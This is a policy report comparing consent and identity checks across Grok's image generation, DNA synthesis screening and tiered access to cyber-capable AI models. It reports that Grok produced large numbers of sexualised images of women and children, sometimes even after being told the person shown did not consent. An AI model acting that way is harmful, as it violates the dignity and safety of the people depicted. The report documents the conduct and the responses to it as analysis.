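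Estimates of the sexualised share vary with the definition and the dates. Conger and colleagues ran two AI models over 525,000 of the images, checked a selection by hand, and concluded that at least 41 percent of the posts, or 1.8 million, were sexualised images of women. CCDH classed 65 percent of a random sample of 20,000 as sexualised, but included people in underwear or swimwear. AI Forensics' *Grok Generating Flood of Sexualized Images of Women and Minors* (2026), which covers an earlier period, found people in minimal attire in 53 percent of more than 20,000 images. None of these studies could measure consent directly, and some of the pictures may show the users who requested them or people who do not exist.

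CCDH also estimated that Grok had made more than 23,000 sexualised images of children. According to figures reproduced by The Decoder, this estimate was scaled up from 101 such images in the sample to a total of 4.6 million images. With so few cases, sampling error alone gives a range of roughly 19,000 to 28,000, not counting mistakes in judging age. The low end of that range is about 1,700 images a day.

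The first restriction came on 8 January, when X limited image creation through the Grok account to paying users. DW reports that the purpose was to stop anonymous users from abusing the tool, so the payment serves as a weak identity check. As with paid voice cloning, it may leave a record for police to follow, but it does not show whether the woman in the photograph consented.

Conger and colleagues report that the limit significantly reduced the number of images, but they give no figure. Price may explain much of the fall, since many people who would make a cruel request for free will not buy a subscription to do it. The drop benefits the people who would otherwise have been depicted, but it does not show that the remaining users had permission or that anyone used the payment records to find an abuser.

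X relied on payment for about a week before announcing that it had stopped the Grok account from editing real people into revealing clothing. According to a company statement quoted by TechSpot (2026), this applies to "all users, including paid subscribers". X also blocked users from generating such images in places where they are illegal. Both measures restrict the output, regardless of who the user is. The inclusion of paid subscribers suggests that X did not trust them with the feature either.

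The second set of restrictions affected the public account but left large gaps. Conger and colleagues found that by 22 January the account was largely ignoring requests for bikinis but still putting women in leotards and one-piece bathing suits. The restrictions did not cover Grok's separate app and website, where users could still make sexual content in private. The count of public posts had become a poor guide to the total because it missed images that moved to private chats.

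Reuters' *Despite new curbs, Elon Musk’s Grok at times produces sexualized images* (2026) describes how nine reporters gave Grok a series of prompts after the January announcement. The chatbot sometimes produced sexualised images even when the reporters warned that the person shown did not consent. A checkbox confirming consent would at least have required the reporters to lie. According to dev.ua, ChatGPT, Gemini and Llama refused similar requests from the same reporters, and xAI answered questions about the test with an automated message, "Legacy Media Lies".

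A reporter for The Verge later had Grok remove clothing from pictures of himself. Engadget's *Grok, which maybe stopped undressing women without their consent, still undresses men* reports that this worked without payment in the app, on the website and through the chatbot on X, so the limit to paying users did not cover every way of reaching the tool. The reporter had consented to the use of his own photographs, but a stranger could have uploaded the same files. In June, IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) reported that an investigation had found such images still on Grok's platform. Hosting them is a separate failure from generating them, since some may have been old, but a company that has promised to stop can at least remove the images it already holds.

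### Laws that ask for consent and laws that ban a use

China's main rule on synthetic media requires steps to obtain the consent of the person shown, rather than forbidding a kind of image or tool. The *Provisions on the Administration of Deep Synthesis of Internet Information Services*, in force since January 2023, cover software that generates or alters text, sound, images and video. Providers must verify users' real identities, for example through a mobile phone number or identity card number, and refuse publishing services to anyone unverified. When a service lets users edit faces or voices, the provider must also prompt them to notify the person concerned and to obtain that person's separate consent, meaning consent to this specific use rather than to general terms.

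Under the Chinese rule, the provider only has to prompt the user to obtain consent. A service could plausibly comply by displaying a notice and having the user confirm it, an attestation much like the one OpenAI adopted for photographs. Sora's original cameo check was more demanding because the person shown had to take part in front of a camera. The Chinese rule is stronger on identity, since users have verified names and the authorities therefore know whom to look for if a victim complains that a user lied about having consent.

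The NO FAKES Act is a proposed US federal law that would ban unauthorised digital copies of a person's voice or likeness, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens Sora 2 safeguards after Bryan Cranston's likeness appears without consent*. OpenAI, SAG-AFTRA and Cranston endorsed the bill in their joint statement. It would give providers a financial reason to keep good evidence of consent, but it leaves them to decide how to collect it. Its protection would also depend heavily on people finding out that someone had copied them, which Cranston was better placed to do than most.

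American legislators have less freedom to restrict deepfakes than Chinese ones. Ostrovsky reports that in August 2025 a federal judge struck down a California law restricting deepfakes during elections, after X sued on free speech grounds. Jameson Spivack of the Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank, told him that such concerns make labelling requirements more common than outright bans. Intimate images are an exception. The Take It Down Act, which became law in May 2025, prohibits publishing intimate images of minors and of adults who have not consented. Platforms must remove such an image within 48 hours, but only after a request. The act does not require any check before a tool creates the image.

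The European Union has gone further and banned the tools themselves. An amendment to its AI Act prohibits "nudification" apps, which turn ordinary photographs into nude ones, and also covers AI-generated child sexual abuse material. The ban has applied since 2 December, as the European Commission announced in *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026). An app built to make nude images of strangers could not avoid the ban by adding a box for users to tick to confirm consent, and no evidence of consent could make a difference for sexual images of children.

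A ban on an output is in one respect much easier for a provider to follow than a consent rule, because the provider can refuse every request to undress a person in a photograph without finding out who the user is, who the person is, or what they have agreed. The other chatbots in the Reuters test did this. A blanket refusal also turns away adults who want such pictures of themselves. Few people would consider that a serious loss, but the same approach to all video of real people would have ended Sora's cameos along with the family photographs. Consent checks make more sense for uses that are harmless or welcome when the person agrees, and bans for uses where a false claim of consent does great damage and honest demand is small.

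Both kinds of law depend on a company that regulators can reach, so neither covers people who run a downloaded image model at home. Even large companies may not change quickly. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*, asks whether Europe needs more AI regulation or should enforce the rules it has. The Digital Services Act already required the largest platforms to deal with systemic risks before Grok's users began digitally undressing people, and the European Commission's investigation now tests whether that duty has any practical effect. In Britain, the communications regulator Ofcom (2026) was still publishing updates on its own Grok investigation in October, nine months after the surge.

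## DNA synthesis: screening the customer and the order

A DNA supplier can check the order as well as the customer, because software can usually tell a gene for a toxin from a gene for a harmless enzyme before the supplier makes anything. Voice and face services mostly cannot examine their product for danger. A cloned voice, for example, sounds the same whether or not the speaker agreed to the copy. The US government recommended customer and order screening for 14 years before it made them a condition of research funding, and it still does not require them for buyers who take no federal money.

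### From order to shipment

When a university laboratory orders a gene from a dangerous bacterium for vaccine research, the supplier first checks who the buyer is. *Implementing emerging customer screening standards for nucleic acid synthesis* compares recent rules from the international standards body ISO, the British and US governments, and the International Gene Synthesis Consortium. Under all of them, suppliers should verify every customer's identity, whatever the order contains, and for most orders this is the only check on the customer.

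The supplier also screens the sequence. DNA is a chain of units called nucleotides, which biologists write as a string of letters, and screening software compares the ordered string with databases of known sequences. IFP's *Preventing the Misuse of DNA Synthesis* describes one common rule, under which the software flags an order if its closest match comes from a harmful pathogen. The supplier's bioinformatics experts then review the order. Under the 2024 US framework, suppliers examined each order in stretches of 200 nucleotides. The policy that replaced it in November 2026 applies to every order of 50 nucleotides or more. Screening shorter pieces catches more harmful sequences, but it probably also flags more harmless DNA by chance, which staff then have to review.

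Suppliers could exempt a sequence from customer legitimacy checks if it met the 2024 framework's definition of a sequence of concern but posed no known risk, according to *Providers* (2025), the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's guide to the framework.

The vaccine gene is not exempt, so the supplier checks whether the order is legitimate. It asks about the laboratory's work and facilities, and whether the gene fits the project described, because a genuine microbiologist can order something unrelated to her research. If the buyer resells DNA, the supplier also needs to know about the eventual user. The legal review *Biosecurity in the age of synthetic nucleic acids* reports that the ISO standard calls for a procedure covering customers, principal users and end users. According to *Synthetic Nucleic Acid Screening*, from ASPR, the US health department's preparedness office, US guidance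 from 2023 also recommends that everyone involved keep records when a sequence of concern is transferred.

If the answers are satisfactory, the supplier ships the gene. Otherwise it refuses the order, and under the new US policy it must also report any concern it could not resolve. A refusal alone leaves the customer free to try another company. *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad, Schmitt and Alexanian, 2026) sets out the plans of Sentinel Bio, a DNA security non-profit, and describes reports to law enforcement as an increasingly important complement to refusals. HHS proposed eight years of record-keeping in 2009, and the new policy makes it compulsory for both screening records and suppliers' exchanges with customers.

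*Evaluating AI-assisted customer verification for synthetic nucleic acid screening* cites an estimate that legitimacy screening costs £0.95 per order for orders longer than 200 base pairs, yet still names cost as a major barrier to adoption. Suppliers compete on price and speed. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security (2025) reports that some companies in the United States, and many abroad, skip screening to save money, which gives them an advantage over companies that screen.

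### How the two checks depend on each other

A vaccine researcher and someone building a weapon might order the same gene, and only a check on the customer could tell them apart. A supplier cannot investigate every buyer of harmless DNA as thoroughly as it would a buyer of toxin genes, so it uses the ordered sequence to decide which customers to question. Screening can fail because the software misses a dangerous sequence and nobody asks the customer for a reason, or because the software flags the sequence but a reviewer accepts a weak explanation.

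If a supplier's software flagged 95 percent of dangerous orders and its reviewers turned away half of the buyers with no legitimate purpose, the supplier would stop about 48 percent of dangerous orders from such buyers (0.95 × 0.5), assuming the two rates are independent. Perfect software would raise this only to 50 percent. With the same software, reviewers who turned away 90 percent of these buyers would raise it to about 86 percent.

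The 95 percent in this example is realistic for ordinary sequences. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) sent a blinded set of sequences to the developers of several screening tools. *Inter-tool analysis of a NIST dataset for assessing baseline nucleic acid sequence screening* reports that every tool flagged more than 95 percent of the sequences of concern and had an overall accuracy above 97 percent. Most disagreements involved a single tool and came from differences in method or in the definition of a sequence of concern. The test covered only baseline screening, so it does not show how the tools handle the hardest cases. It also did not test the reviewers. There is no comparable figure for them, and the 50 percent above is invented.

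### Voluntary screening and the MIT test

The 2010 HHS guidance was voluntary for suppliers. According to *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies*, companies first explored screening before that, about 20 years ago, partly because they wanted any later government requirements to be well reasoned. Members of the International Gene Synthesis Consortium committed to a shared protocol for screening sequences and verifying that customers have a legitimate reason to order flagged ones.

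The consortium is often credited with 80 percent of the world's commercial gene synthesis capacity. The Arms Control Association's *Regulatory Gaps in Benchtop Nucleic Acid Synthesis Create Biosecurity Vulnerabilities* notes that this is the consortium's own estimate from 2017. The market may have changed in the nine years since. Because the figure measures capacity, the remaining fifth could include many small companies. It also doesn't measure how well members kept their promises to screen.

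In October 2023 researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) tested 38 suppliers by placing orders that should have prompted questions, on behalf of an organisation that had no laboratory. Thirty-six suppliers shipped, including 12 of the 13 consortium members. One supplier asked for proof that the work had been approved.

Suppliers did poorly whether or not they belonged to the consortium. Outside it, 24 of 25 shipped. Membership made no visible difference, although a sample of 13 members could easily hide a modest one. A legitimacy check is supposed to cover the customer's facilities, and an organisation with no laboratory has no obvious use for hazardous DNA unless it employs a contractor. Most of these suppliers evidently either did not ask about facilities or accepted the answer.

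The total does not show which check failed. A supplier could have shipped because its software did not flag the order, or because a reviewer approved the customer after a flag. In the first case, nobody checked whether the customer was legitimate, so the test is evidence only about the software. The test is even weaker evidence about identity verification, because a supplier that correctly established the organisation's name and address could still have shipped.

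Suppliers have a reasonable defence on the second point. The people behind the orders were researchers with no harmful purpose, so a reviewer who looked into them and approved the sale would have judged their intentions correctly. But a correct guess is a weak safeguard, and the single request for proof of approval suggests that few reviewers checked carefully. The test does not show how the same suppliers would have treated a private individual or a customer with false papers.

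Monrad and his co-authors want 90 percent of suppliers to identify sequences of concern correctly in realistic tests by 2030. They argue that, because of recent technical advances, screening only gene-length orders is no longer a sufficient safeguard on its own. They also warn that the growing abilities of AI agents may make many current screening protocols inadequate until developers patch them. Good scores on a baseline software test therefore do not show how suppliers would do in a repeat of the MIT exercise.

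### The federal rules since 2024

The MIT researchers ran their test while American screening was still voluntary. Six months later, on 29 April 2024, the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) released its *Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, as President Biden's executive order on AI had directed. Federal agencies would require the life scientists they funded to buy synthetic DNA, and the machines that make it, only from companies that followed the framework. This gave suppliers a commercial reason to screen, because they would otherwise lose federally funded customers.

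The framework called for suppliers to verify their customers, but it was weak on proof that suppliers complied. A company could qualify by posting a statement of compliance on its website or by sending one to the customer and the funding agency. The CDC, the US public health agency, prepared a template for the statement. This system relied largely on the supplier's word, much as a voice-cloning company relies on a customer's word when the customer ticks a box.

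The framework also had little time to work. Its main requirements took effect on 26 April 2025, according to the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Understanding and Implementing Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening Policies in the US*. Nine days later, President Trump signed an order on the safety of biological research requiring agencies to revise or replace the framework, according to ASPR's *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*. The replacement came on 5 November 2026, 15 months after the order's deadline.

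The new policy keeps the link to federal funding but changes how suppliers prove compliance. They must send orders through a screening service, called a Screener, that NIST has tested and verified. According to CITI Program's *National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, a summary for research institutions, HHS and the agriculture department will publish a list of approved companies, called Adherent Suppliers. NTI adds that NIST will run adversarial tests on both the Screeners and the suppliers. Screeners will report flagged orders directly to federal authorities such as the FBI, so reporting will no longer depend entirely on suppliers' willingness to do it.

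The penalties fall mainly on the buyers. A researcher who commits a violation can lose their funding immediately and be barred from federal money for up to five years, and the violation can count against the whole institution. The government can also use the False Claims Act, its law against defrauding the state. A university with hundreds of laboratories therefore has good reason to control where its staff buy DNA. 王 reports that Kevin Esvelt of MIT expects this to create a great deal of work for institutional biosafety officers.

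| Measure | Whom it covers | How suppliers show that they comply | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| HHS guidance, 2010 | Suppliers of double-stranded DNA, as a recommendation | No proof required | Replaced by the 2023 revision |
| Consortium protocol | Consortium members | A commitment to the shared protocol | In use, in an updated version |
| US framework, 2024 | Suppliers and machine makers serving federally funded life scientists | Their own attestation | Replaced |
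| US national policy, November 2026 | Suppliers and machine makers serving federally funded life scientists | NIST-verified screening, adversarial tests and a public list | Being phased in; full force in October 2027 |
| S. 3741, January 2026 | Anyone selling synthetic DNA or synthesisers to people in the United States | Audits and adversarial tests at random intervals | Not enacted |

Experts quoted by 王 mostly welcomed the policy. Drew Endy of Stanford University called the move from voluntary to verified screening real progress, and Esvelt said it would make DNA harder to misuse. Endy also pointed out that NIST has a lot to do in a short time and may not get the money. NTI notes that NIST's duties under the policy depend on available funds. Without a working NIST programme, no Screeners would be verified, and the main improvement over the 2024 framework would not take effect.

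A public list of approved suppliers helps honest laboratories find a compliant company, but it also shows malicious buyers which companies are missing. Monrad and his co-authors want policies to leave such buyers unsure which companies might let an order through. Some of the missing companies may screen carefully but have no federally funded customers. The list becomes less useful to a malicious buyer as more companies join.

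### The gap for private buyers

Under the policy, agencies should implement it in a way that "encourages its applicability to all synthetic nucleic acid orders", but NTI found no mechanism to extend it from federally funded buyers to private ones. Suppliers with both kinds of customer may find it simpler to run one system for everyone. A supplier that sells only to private customers has little reason to pay for screening, and customers whom other suppliers have refused are likely to be private.

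A bill in the U.S. Senate would close most of this gap. The *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026* (S. 3741), introduced on 29 January by Republican Tom Cotton and Democrat Amy Klobuchar, would give the Commerce Department one year to write binding rules for companies that sell synthetic DNA or synthesisers to people in the United States, whether or not federal money is involved. Suppliers would have to verify each customer's identity and legitimacy. Auditors would check their work and test them with adversarial orders at random intervals, and a supplier that failed would get a grace period before losing its approved status. Courts could award damages of up to $500,000 against an individual and $750,000 against a company.

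To reduce the burden on ordinary customers, the bill would also let suppliers offer faster review to accredited universities and other institutions with a good record, and would exempt clearly harmless products from customer screening. Faster review is sensible for a large university that places thousands of orders, but it relies on the university knowing what its members are buying. An institution's good record is weak evidence about a new member of staff. AI developers face the same difficulty when they give trusted scientists access to biological capabilities.

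S. 3741 has made little visible progress. Some months into 2026, AIP's bill tracker, *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026*, listed no action after the bill's introduction. A House bill on synthesis security, H.R. 10197, was introduced on 31 August and went to the Energy and Commerce Committee, according to PolicySoup's *H.R. 10197 (119th) Congressional Activities* (2026). In July, the House passed a narrower bill on screening standards, according to the House Science Committee's *Chairman Babin Applauds House Passage of Bipartisan Biosecurity and Geothermal Legislation*. NTI now wants the sponsors to merge S. 3741 and H.R. 10197 and pass the result early in the next Congress, which begins in January 2027. It also wants the law to cover American suppliers' sales to foreign customers, whereas S. 3741 defines suppliers by their sales to people in the United States.

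Mandatory screening has prominent support. On 3 June 2026 researchers, technologists and former White House officials published an open letter, reproduced in GEN's *Open Letter* (2026), calling for mandatory screening and record-keeping. FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026), from one of the organisers, lists among the signatories the chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI, Nobel laureates, and leaders of American DNA companies. Wormuth, who heads NTI, said she signed because AI now outperforms many virologists with doctorates on questions about laboratory skills. She argues that control over the physical material matters more if expertise becomes easier to obtain.

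Some of the signatories also have commercial reasons to support the letter. Checks on DNA orders could stop some misuse that an AI company's safety classifiers miss, and another industry would pay for them. Suppliers that already screen would benefit from a law that imposed the same cost on cheaper rivals. Neither motive makes the proposal wrong, and the suppliers know better than anyone whether the checks are affordable. But they should not write the standard alone. Hopkins lists regulatory capture, in which an industry gains control of its own regulator, among the risks.

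### Europe, Britain and China

The European Commission has included gene synthesis screening in its proposed biotechnology legislation, according to a January briefing by the advocacy group ARI (2026). The proposal will not be binding until the European Parliament and the member states adopt it. If they do, the European rule could apply more widely than the American policy, because it would not have to depend on research grants.

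Screening guidance from Britain's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology follows the same tiers as the American and industry rules, with identity checks for everyone and closer questions about sequences of concern. A British supplier that follows it will be well prepared for a binding rule, but the guidance does little to make a company screen if it would rather save the money.

China's position is less clear. *Compounding Asymmetries in Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* (Zakaria, Peresson and colleagues, 2026) lists the United States, the European Union, New Zealand and Britain as places where screening has become central to biosecurity policy. China is missing from that list and from Hopkins's international comparison, but these omissions are only weak evidence that it has no screening mandate. Chinese suppliers can adopt the ISO standard voluntarily. That standard covers DNA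 but not RNA, which is odd because many dangerous viruses have RNA genomes.

Zakaria and colleagues also find that many suppliers have no explicit mandate to screen, particularly in low- and middle-income countries. Hopkins expects the American market to bring about some of the screening abroad that treaties have not, because foreign companies that want American customers will have to screen. This is plausible for large exporters, but it will not affect suppliers that sell only at home, and an exporter could screen only its American orders.

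### What a shared system could detect

Each supplier sees only the orders it receives. If a laboratory splits its orders among four suppliers, a pattern that would be worrying across all the orders could look unremarkable to each supplier. One company cannot solve this by improving its own software, because the missing information is in other companies' records.

Customers would object if suppliers pooled their order records. A biotechnology company's DNA orders can reveal what product it is developing, and it would not want its competitors, or even a government office, to read them. A privacy-preserving system tries to let suppliers compare orders without disclosing them. Each supplier encodes the relevant details of an order before sending them to a shared service. The service can test whether coded entries from different suppliers belong together and relate to a sequence of concern, but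 it cannot read the underlying designs. When it finds a match, it alerts the suppliers, and their staff can question the customer with more information.

S. 3741 would require suppliers to be able to take part in such a system, run by the Commerce Department or an independent organisation. Suppliers would submit information about orders for potential sequences of concern, and the bill would exempt customer details from public records requests. The November policy may achieve a little of this indirectly, because a Screener that serves several suppliers receives orders from all of them. However, its contracts and privacy duties may prevent it from comparing those orders.

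A shared service can connect purchases to one buyer more reliably if each supplier has verified the buyer's identity. It also needs wide participation, because it has no record of orders placed with suppliers outside it. It will raise false alarms, since honest laboratories often divide their orders to get a better price or faster delivery. An alert should therefore lead to a legitimacy check rather than an automatic refusal.

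### Benchtop synthesisers

A benchtop synthesiser makes DNA inside the customer's own laboratory. This saves the scientist days of waiting, but it removes the supplier who would have inspected each order. HHS revised its guidance in 2023 partly because these machines had become common (Federal Register, 2023). The revised guidance recommended that manufacturers verify their customers' legitimacy and that the machines identify sequences of concern before making them.

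The manufacturer has one good opportunity to check the customer, when it sells the machine. It can confirm that the buyer is a real institution with a credible use for the equipment, and under the 2024 framework it was supposed to report suspicious orders for machines, according to Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Manufacturers* (2024). But a machine may stay in service for years. A student who uses it in its third year may have arrived at the university after the sale, and perhaps nobody outside the laboratory will know what the student makes.

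The November policy therefore adds a check on every job. A new machine bought under the policy must block any sequence that a verified Screener has not authorised, with limited offline use allowed under conditions that NIST has verified. Checking the customer is harder. A mail-order supplier's staff can hold a flagged order while they question the buyer, but when a machine blocks a job, someone still has to find out who is using it and why, and the laboratory may be impatient for an answer. The check also relies on the security of the machine's software, which is why the 2024 framework called for manufacturers to attend to cybersecurity.

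This obligation does not apply to machines already in laboratories. The policy encourages manufacturers to offer trade-ins or buy back old machines, but does not require either. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University told *Science* that these machines could still be misused. She also regards synthesis screening as only one of many measures, and would put more money into vaccines and hospital preparedness, which also help against natural outbreaks.

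S. 3741 would extend customer and sequence checks to companies that sell or resell synthesisers, and ISO is developing a standard for the machines. Both will need people to work out the technical details. Monrad and his co-authors consider secure benchtop machines necessary for their 2030 goals, but as far as they can tell, nobody works on the problem full-time.

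## Frontier models: identity tiers and trusted access

An AI developer can offer the same model to different customers with different restrictions, whereas a DNA supplier can only ship a gene or refuse to. An ordinary subscriber who asks for a working attack on server software gets a refusal, while a security tester whose employer has passed a review may get the code. Anthropic and OpenAI both run such trusted access programmes for computer security. Each company checks who its users are and what work they do, then relaxes some safeguards for them.

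### Relaxing safeguards or withholding the model

A hosted model usually has two layers of safeguards. Safety classifiers are separate from the model, and the model itself is trained to decline some requests, so it may refuse even when no classifier blocks the request. A developer can loosen a classifier for one account without affecting others, but changing what the model itself will do generally takes further training, which produces a separate model that needs its own access rules.

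Some requests stay blocked even for verified users. Anthropic's *Real time cyber safeguards on Claude*, which predates the company's present tiers, separates prohibited work from high-risk "dual-use" work, and verification unlocks only the dual-use work. For example, a verified user can get help writing an exploit to test a client's server, but not help with extortion.

A developer can instead limit the model to a few partners. Outsiders then cannot send it requests, so the developer doesn't have to rely on classifiers to stop them from misusing it. The developer also has far fewer customers to check, and may already know most of them. But an honest hospital or small software company outside the group gets no benefit from the model. Anthropic began with partner-only access in April 2026 and had moved to tiered access by October.

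### Project Glasswing

In April Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose model that was unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws, and said it did not plan to release the model to the public. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the model had found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had gone undetected for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Anthropic gave access to eleven launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. It committed up to $100 million in usage credits for them to scan their own code and open-source projects.

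On 2 June Anthropic added about 150 organisations to Project Glasswing, bringing the total to about 200, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Offers Mythos Model Access to 150 Additional Groups* (2026). The new members came from more than 15 countries and industries such as power, water and healthcare. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) explains that the company chose them because of the damage an attack could do. It estimated that, for most partners, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. Each new member had to meet security requirements before getting access. Anthropic declined to name them, so outsiders cannot judge its choices.

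According to an estimate in the same announcement, hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and software maintainers would probably need the most advanced cyber tools. A developer cannot choose that many partners by hand, so Anthropic tried two other ways of widening access during the summer.

Anthropic first released Claude Fable 5, a version of the Mythos-class model with classifiers that block dual-use cyber work. If the classifiers work, Fable's users get the model's general ability without most of its usefulness to an intruder. In August Anthropic also began supplying the model's results without direct access to the model. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) describes Claude Security, a product that runs Mythos 5 on a customer's code and returns a list of flaws with suggested fixes. The customer never prompts Mythos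 5, so cannot ask it for an exploit. Anthropic argues that direct access carries the greatest risk and that a user who receives only a patch or an alert can do much less harm. This argument is persuasive for patches, but a list of flaws is more sensitive because it would help an intruder if the code belonged to someone else. The arrangement therefore depends on customers scanning only code they own.

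### Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program

Some defenders need to prompt the model themselves. System owners hire penetration testers to attack their systems and report weaknesses, which the testers cannot do from a fixed list of patches. Since April, Anthropic had been giving vetted security teams looser safeguards on its Opus and Sonnet models through the Cyber Verification Program. On 6 October it merged that programme with Glasswing, and it now offers three tiers, all of which include the Mythos models.

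| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work it covers | Incident response, malware analysis, checking and ranking flaws | Authorised penetration tests, exploit development, offensive tools | Authorised attacks on critical systems such as power grids, and research into the most severe techniques |
| Who may apply | Organisations and individuals | Organisations | Organisations |
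| Main evidence | Verified identity and a description of the work | Also a record in offensive testing | Also authority to test such systems, and details of work that Red Team Access does not allow |
| Limit on approved users | None by default | 75 | 25 |
| Target for a decision | Two days | Two weeks, though reviews now take longer | None |

The second tier requires much stronger evidence than the first. An applicant for Defense Access proves their identity, describes some security work, attests to basic account security and accepts the terms. This process verifies identity but relies on the applicant's own statement of purpose. It links misuse to a real person or company, but a dishonest applicant with a genuine passport could probably describe plausible work.

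Red Team Access requires applicants to prove they are legitimate. A testing firm can qualify with a recognised industry accreditation, membership of an international body for incident response teams, or a recent public credit for discovering a flaw. A smaller firm without any of these must show a business registration at least a year old, public information about its services, two testers with offensive security certificates, and a redacted contract, report or client reference from the past 12 months. Anthropic prefers evidence it can confirm in a public registry, and warns that a LinkedIn profile or screenshot usually isn't enough. The one-year minimum excludes companies newly registered just to apply, but it also excludes honest new firms.

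Anthropic and the US government jointly review every application for Specialized Access. Existing Glasswing members move into this tier. A company that runs a power station has to show that it is authorised to attack infrastructure systems in tests and that the Red Team tier doesn't cover the work, because Anthropic considers Defense Access enough for most infrastructure operators. The joint review gives Anthropic access to knowledge it lacks, perhaps including intelligence about an applicant. It also gives US officials a say in which foreign banks or grid operators can use the tool.

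The limits on the number of users make it easier to know who has access. In the two higher tiers, an organisation may add only members of the team it named in its application. In Anthropic's Console, the website where developers manage their accounts, every administrator counts towards the limit. If the organisation exceeds the limit, all its workspaces lose the special access until it is back within it.

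Anthropic also limits how approved users log in. Software often connects to a model with an API key, a secret string that works for anyone who has a copy. Defense Access currently allows only keys that expire within seven days, and requires a second proof of identity at login. From 15 December 2026 it will ban keys and require a login method that resists phishing, in which a fake website captures a user's credentials. Console customers in the higher tiers must already turn keys off. Those tiers also require company-controlled devices, and Specialized Access adds single sign-on and malware protection. These rules address stolen credentials, which the original identity check cannot detect.

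The programme's data retention rule, which lets Anthropic look for misuse, also affects access through cloud services. Amazon's Bedrock does not yet let people review automated safety flags, so only customers exempt from data retention can use the programme there. Customers of Google Cloud's Agent Platform must switch on data sharing with Anthropic. Exempt organisations can use the programme internally without retention, which protects their secrets but probably leaves Anthropic with much less to investigate if an employee misuses it.

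Every tier forbids mass destruction of data or devices, denial-of-service attacks, physical damage, extortion, election interference, and any request with stated malicious intent. The last rule will catch only users who say they mean harm. The others are more useful because a classifier can look for signs of the forbidden act without knowing what the user intends. Anthropic warns that approved users may still be blocked from permitted work while it refines the classifiers.

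Approval covers work on an organisation's own systems, and a security firm needs a second approval to work on its clients' systems. The firm's staff can then use Claude for clients, but the clients may receive only finished work that the staff have reviewed. Anthropic will consider products built on Defense Access if customers cannot direct the model or see its raw output. It does not yet accept applications for products whose customers can prompt the model. When a buyer resells DNA, the supplier's check on the buyer reveals little about the eventual user. Anthropic largely avoids a similar problem by not giving the eventual user direct access to the model.

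An organisation that serves customers without this approval can be removed from the programme, and Anthropic can limit or withdraw anyone's access if it sees activity that breaks its policies. A refused applicant keeps access to the ordinary models and can apply again after seven days.

### OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber and Daybreak

In April 2025, OpenAI began requiring organisations that use its API to verify themselves with a government ID before they could use some advanced models. This linked an account to a person but did not test whether that person had a good reason to do security work. OpenAI introduced such a test in February 2026 with Trusted Access for Cyber.

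OpenAI's *Accelerating the cyber defense ecosystem that protects us all* (2026) states that "access should scale with trust, validation, and safeguards". The first organisations it named included Bank of America, Cisco, Cloudflare, Goldman Sachs and the specialist testing firm SpecterOps. OpenAI also gave GPT-5.4-Cyber to the American and British government institutes that test AI models, so they could evaluate its abilities and safeguards.

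In August OpenAI divided the programme, now part of a product range called Daybreak, into two tiers. Daybreak Blue offered the general-purpose model GPT-5.6 Sol without the classifiers that screen cyber requests. Daybreak Red offered GPT-5.6-Cyber, a version that refuses fewer requests and has further training in finding and exploiting flaws. The release responded to a common complaint from defenders, many of whom were running into high refusal rates on frontier models, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026).

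OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports an internal test of advanced requests, such as chaining several exploits together or getting past a login. The ordinary version of GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5 percent of the requests. Removing the classifiers under Daybreak Blue raised this to only 2.0 percent, because the model itself still refused almost everything. GPT-5.6-Cyber completed 95.0 percent, compared with 57.3 percent for its predecessor, GPT-5.5-Cyber.

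For these requests, nearly all the difference therefore came from training, so the access check on the specially trained model matters most. OpenAI chose the test requests for their difficulty and risk, so the results don't measure how useful Blue is for its intended work, such as malware analysis and checking patches, which the classifiers often blocked by mistake. Blue users who pass an identity check and then misuse the model would gain much less than Red users who do the same.

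Individuals can currently apply only for Blue, although in August OpenAI described both tiers as available to approved individuals and organisations. A few individuals have access to Red as exceptions. Applicants must be adults. The verification company Persona runs the identity check, which covers a government ID, KYC checks and signals such as the condition of the user's device, according to Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access*.

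OpenAI also requires individuals to log in with a hardware security key, a small physical device that holds a secret the user cannot copy to another machine. The identity check links a real person to the account, and the key makes it harder for anyone else to use it. OpenAI announced the rule for 1 September 2026, but according to its help pages, existing users have until 1 October. A passkey saved on a phone or in a password manager does not meet the requirement. Users who remove their last qualifying key can lose their approval and have to verify their identity again to regain it.

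The access that each tier gives depends on the model. The table follows the current rules published by OpenAI.

| Model | Ordinary account | Daybreak Blue | Daybreak Red |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna and supported earlier general models | Standard safeguards | Fewer refusals | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-6.1 Sol, GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Astra | Standard safeguards | Standard safeguards, unless the organisation also has Red approval | Fewer refusals |
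| GPT-6.2 Sol, GPT-6.2 Astra | Standard safeguards | Standard safeguards | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-5.6 Cyber | No access | No access | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-6 Cyber | No access | No access | Fewer refusals, after separate approval |

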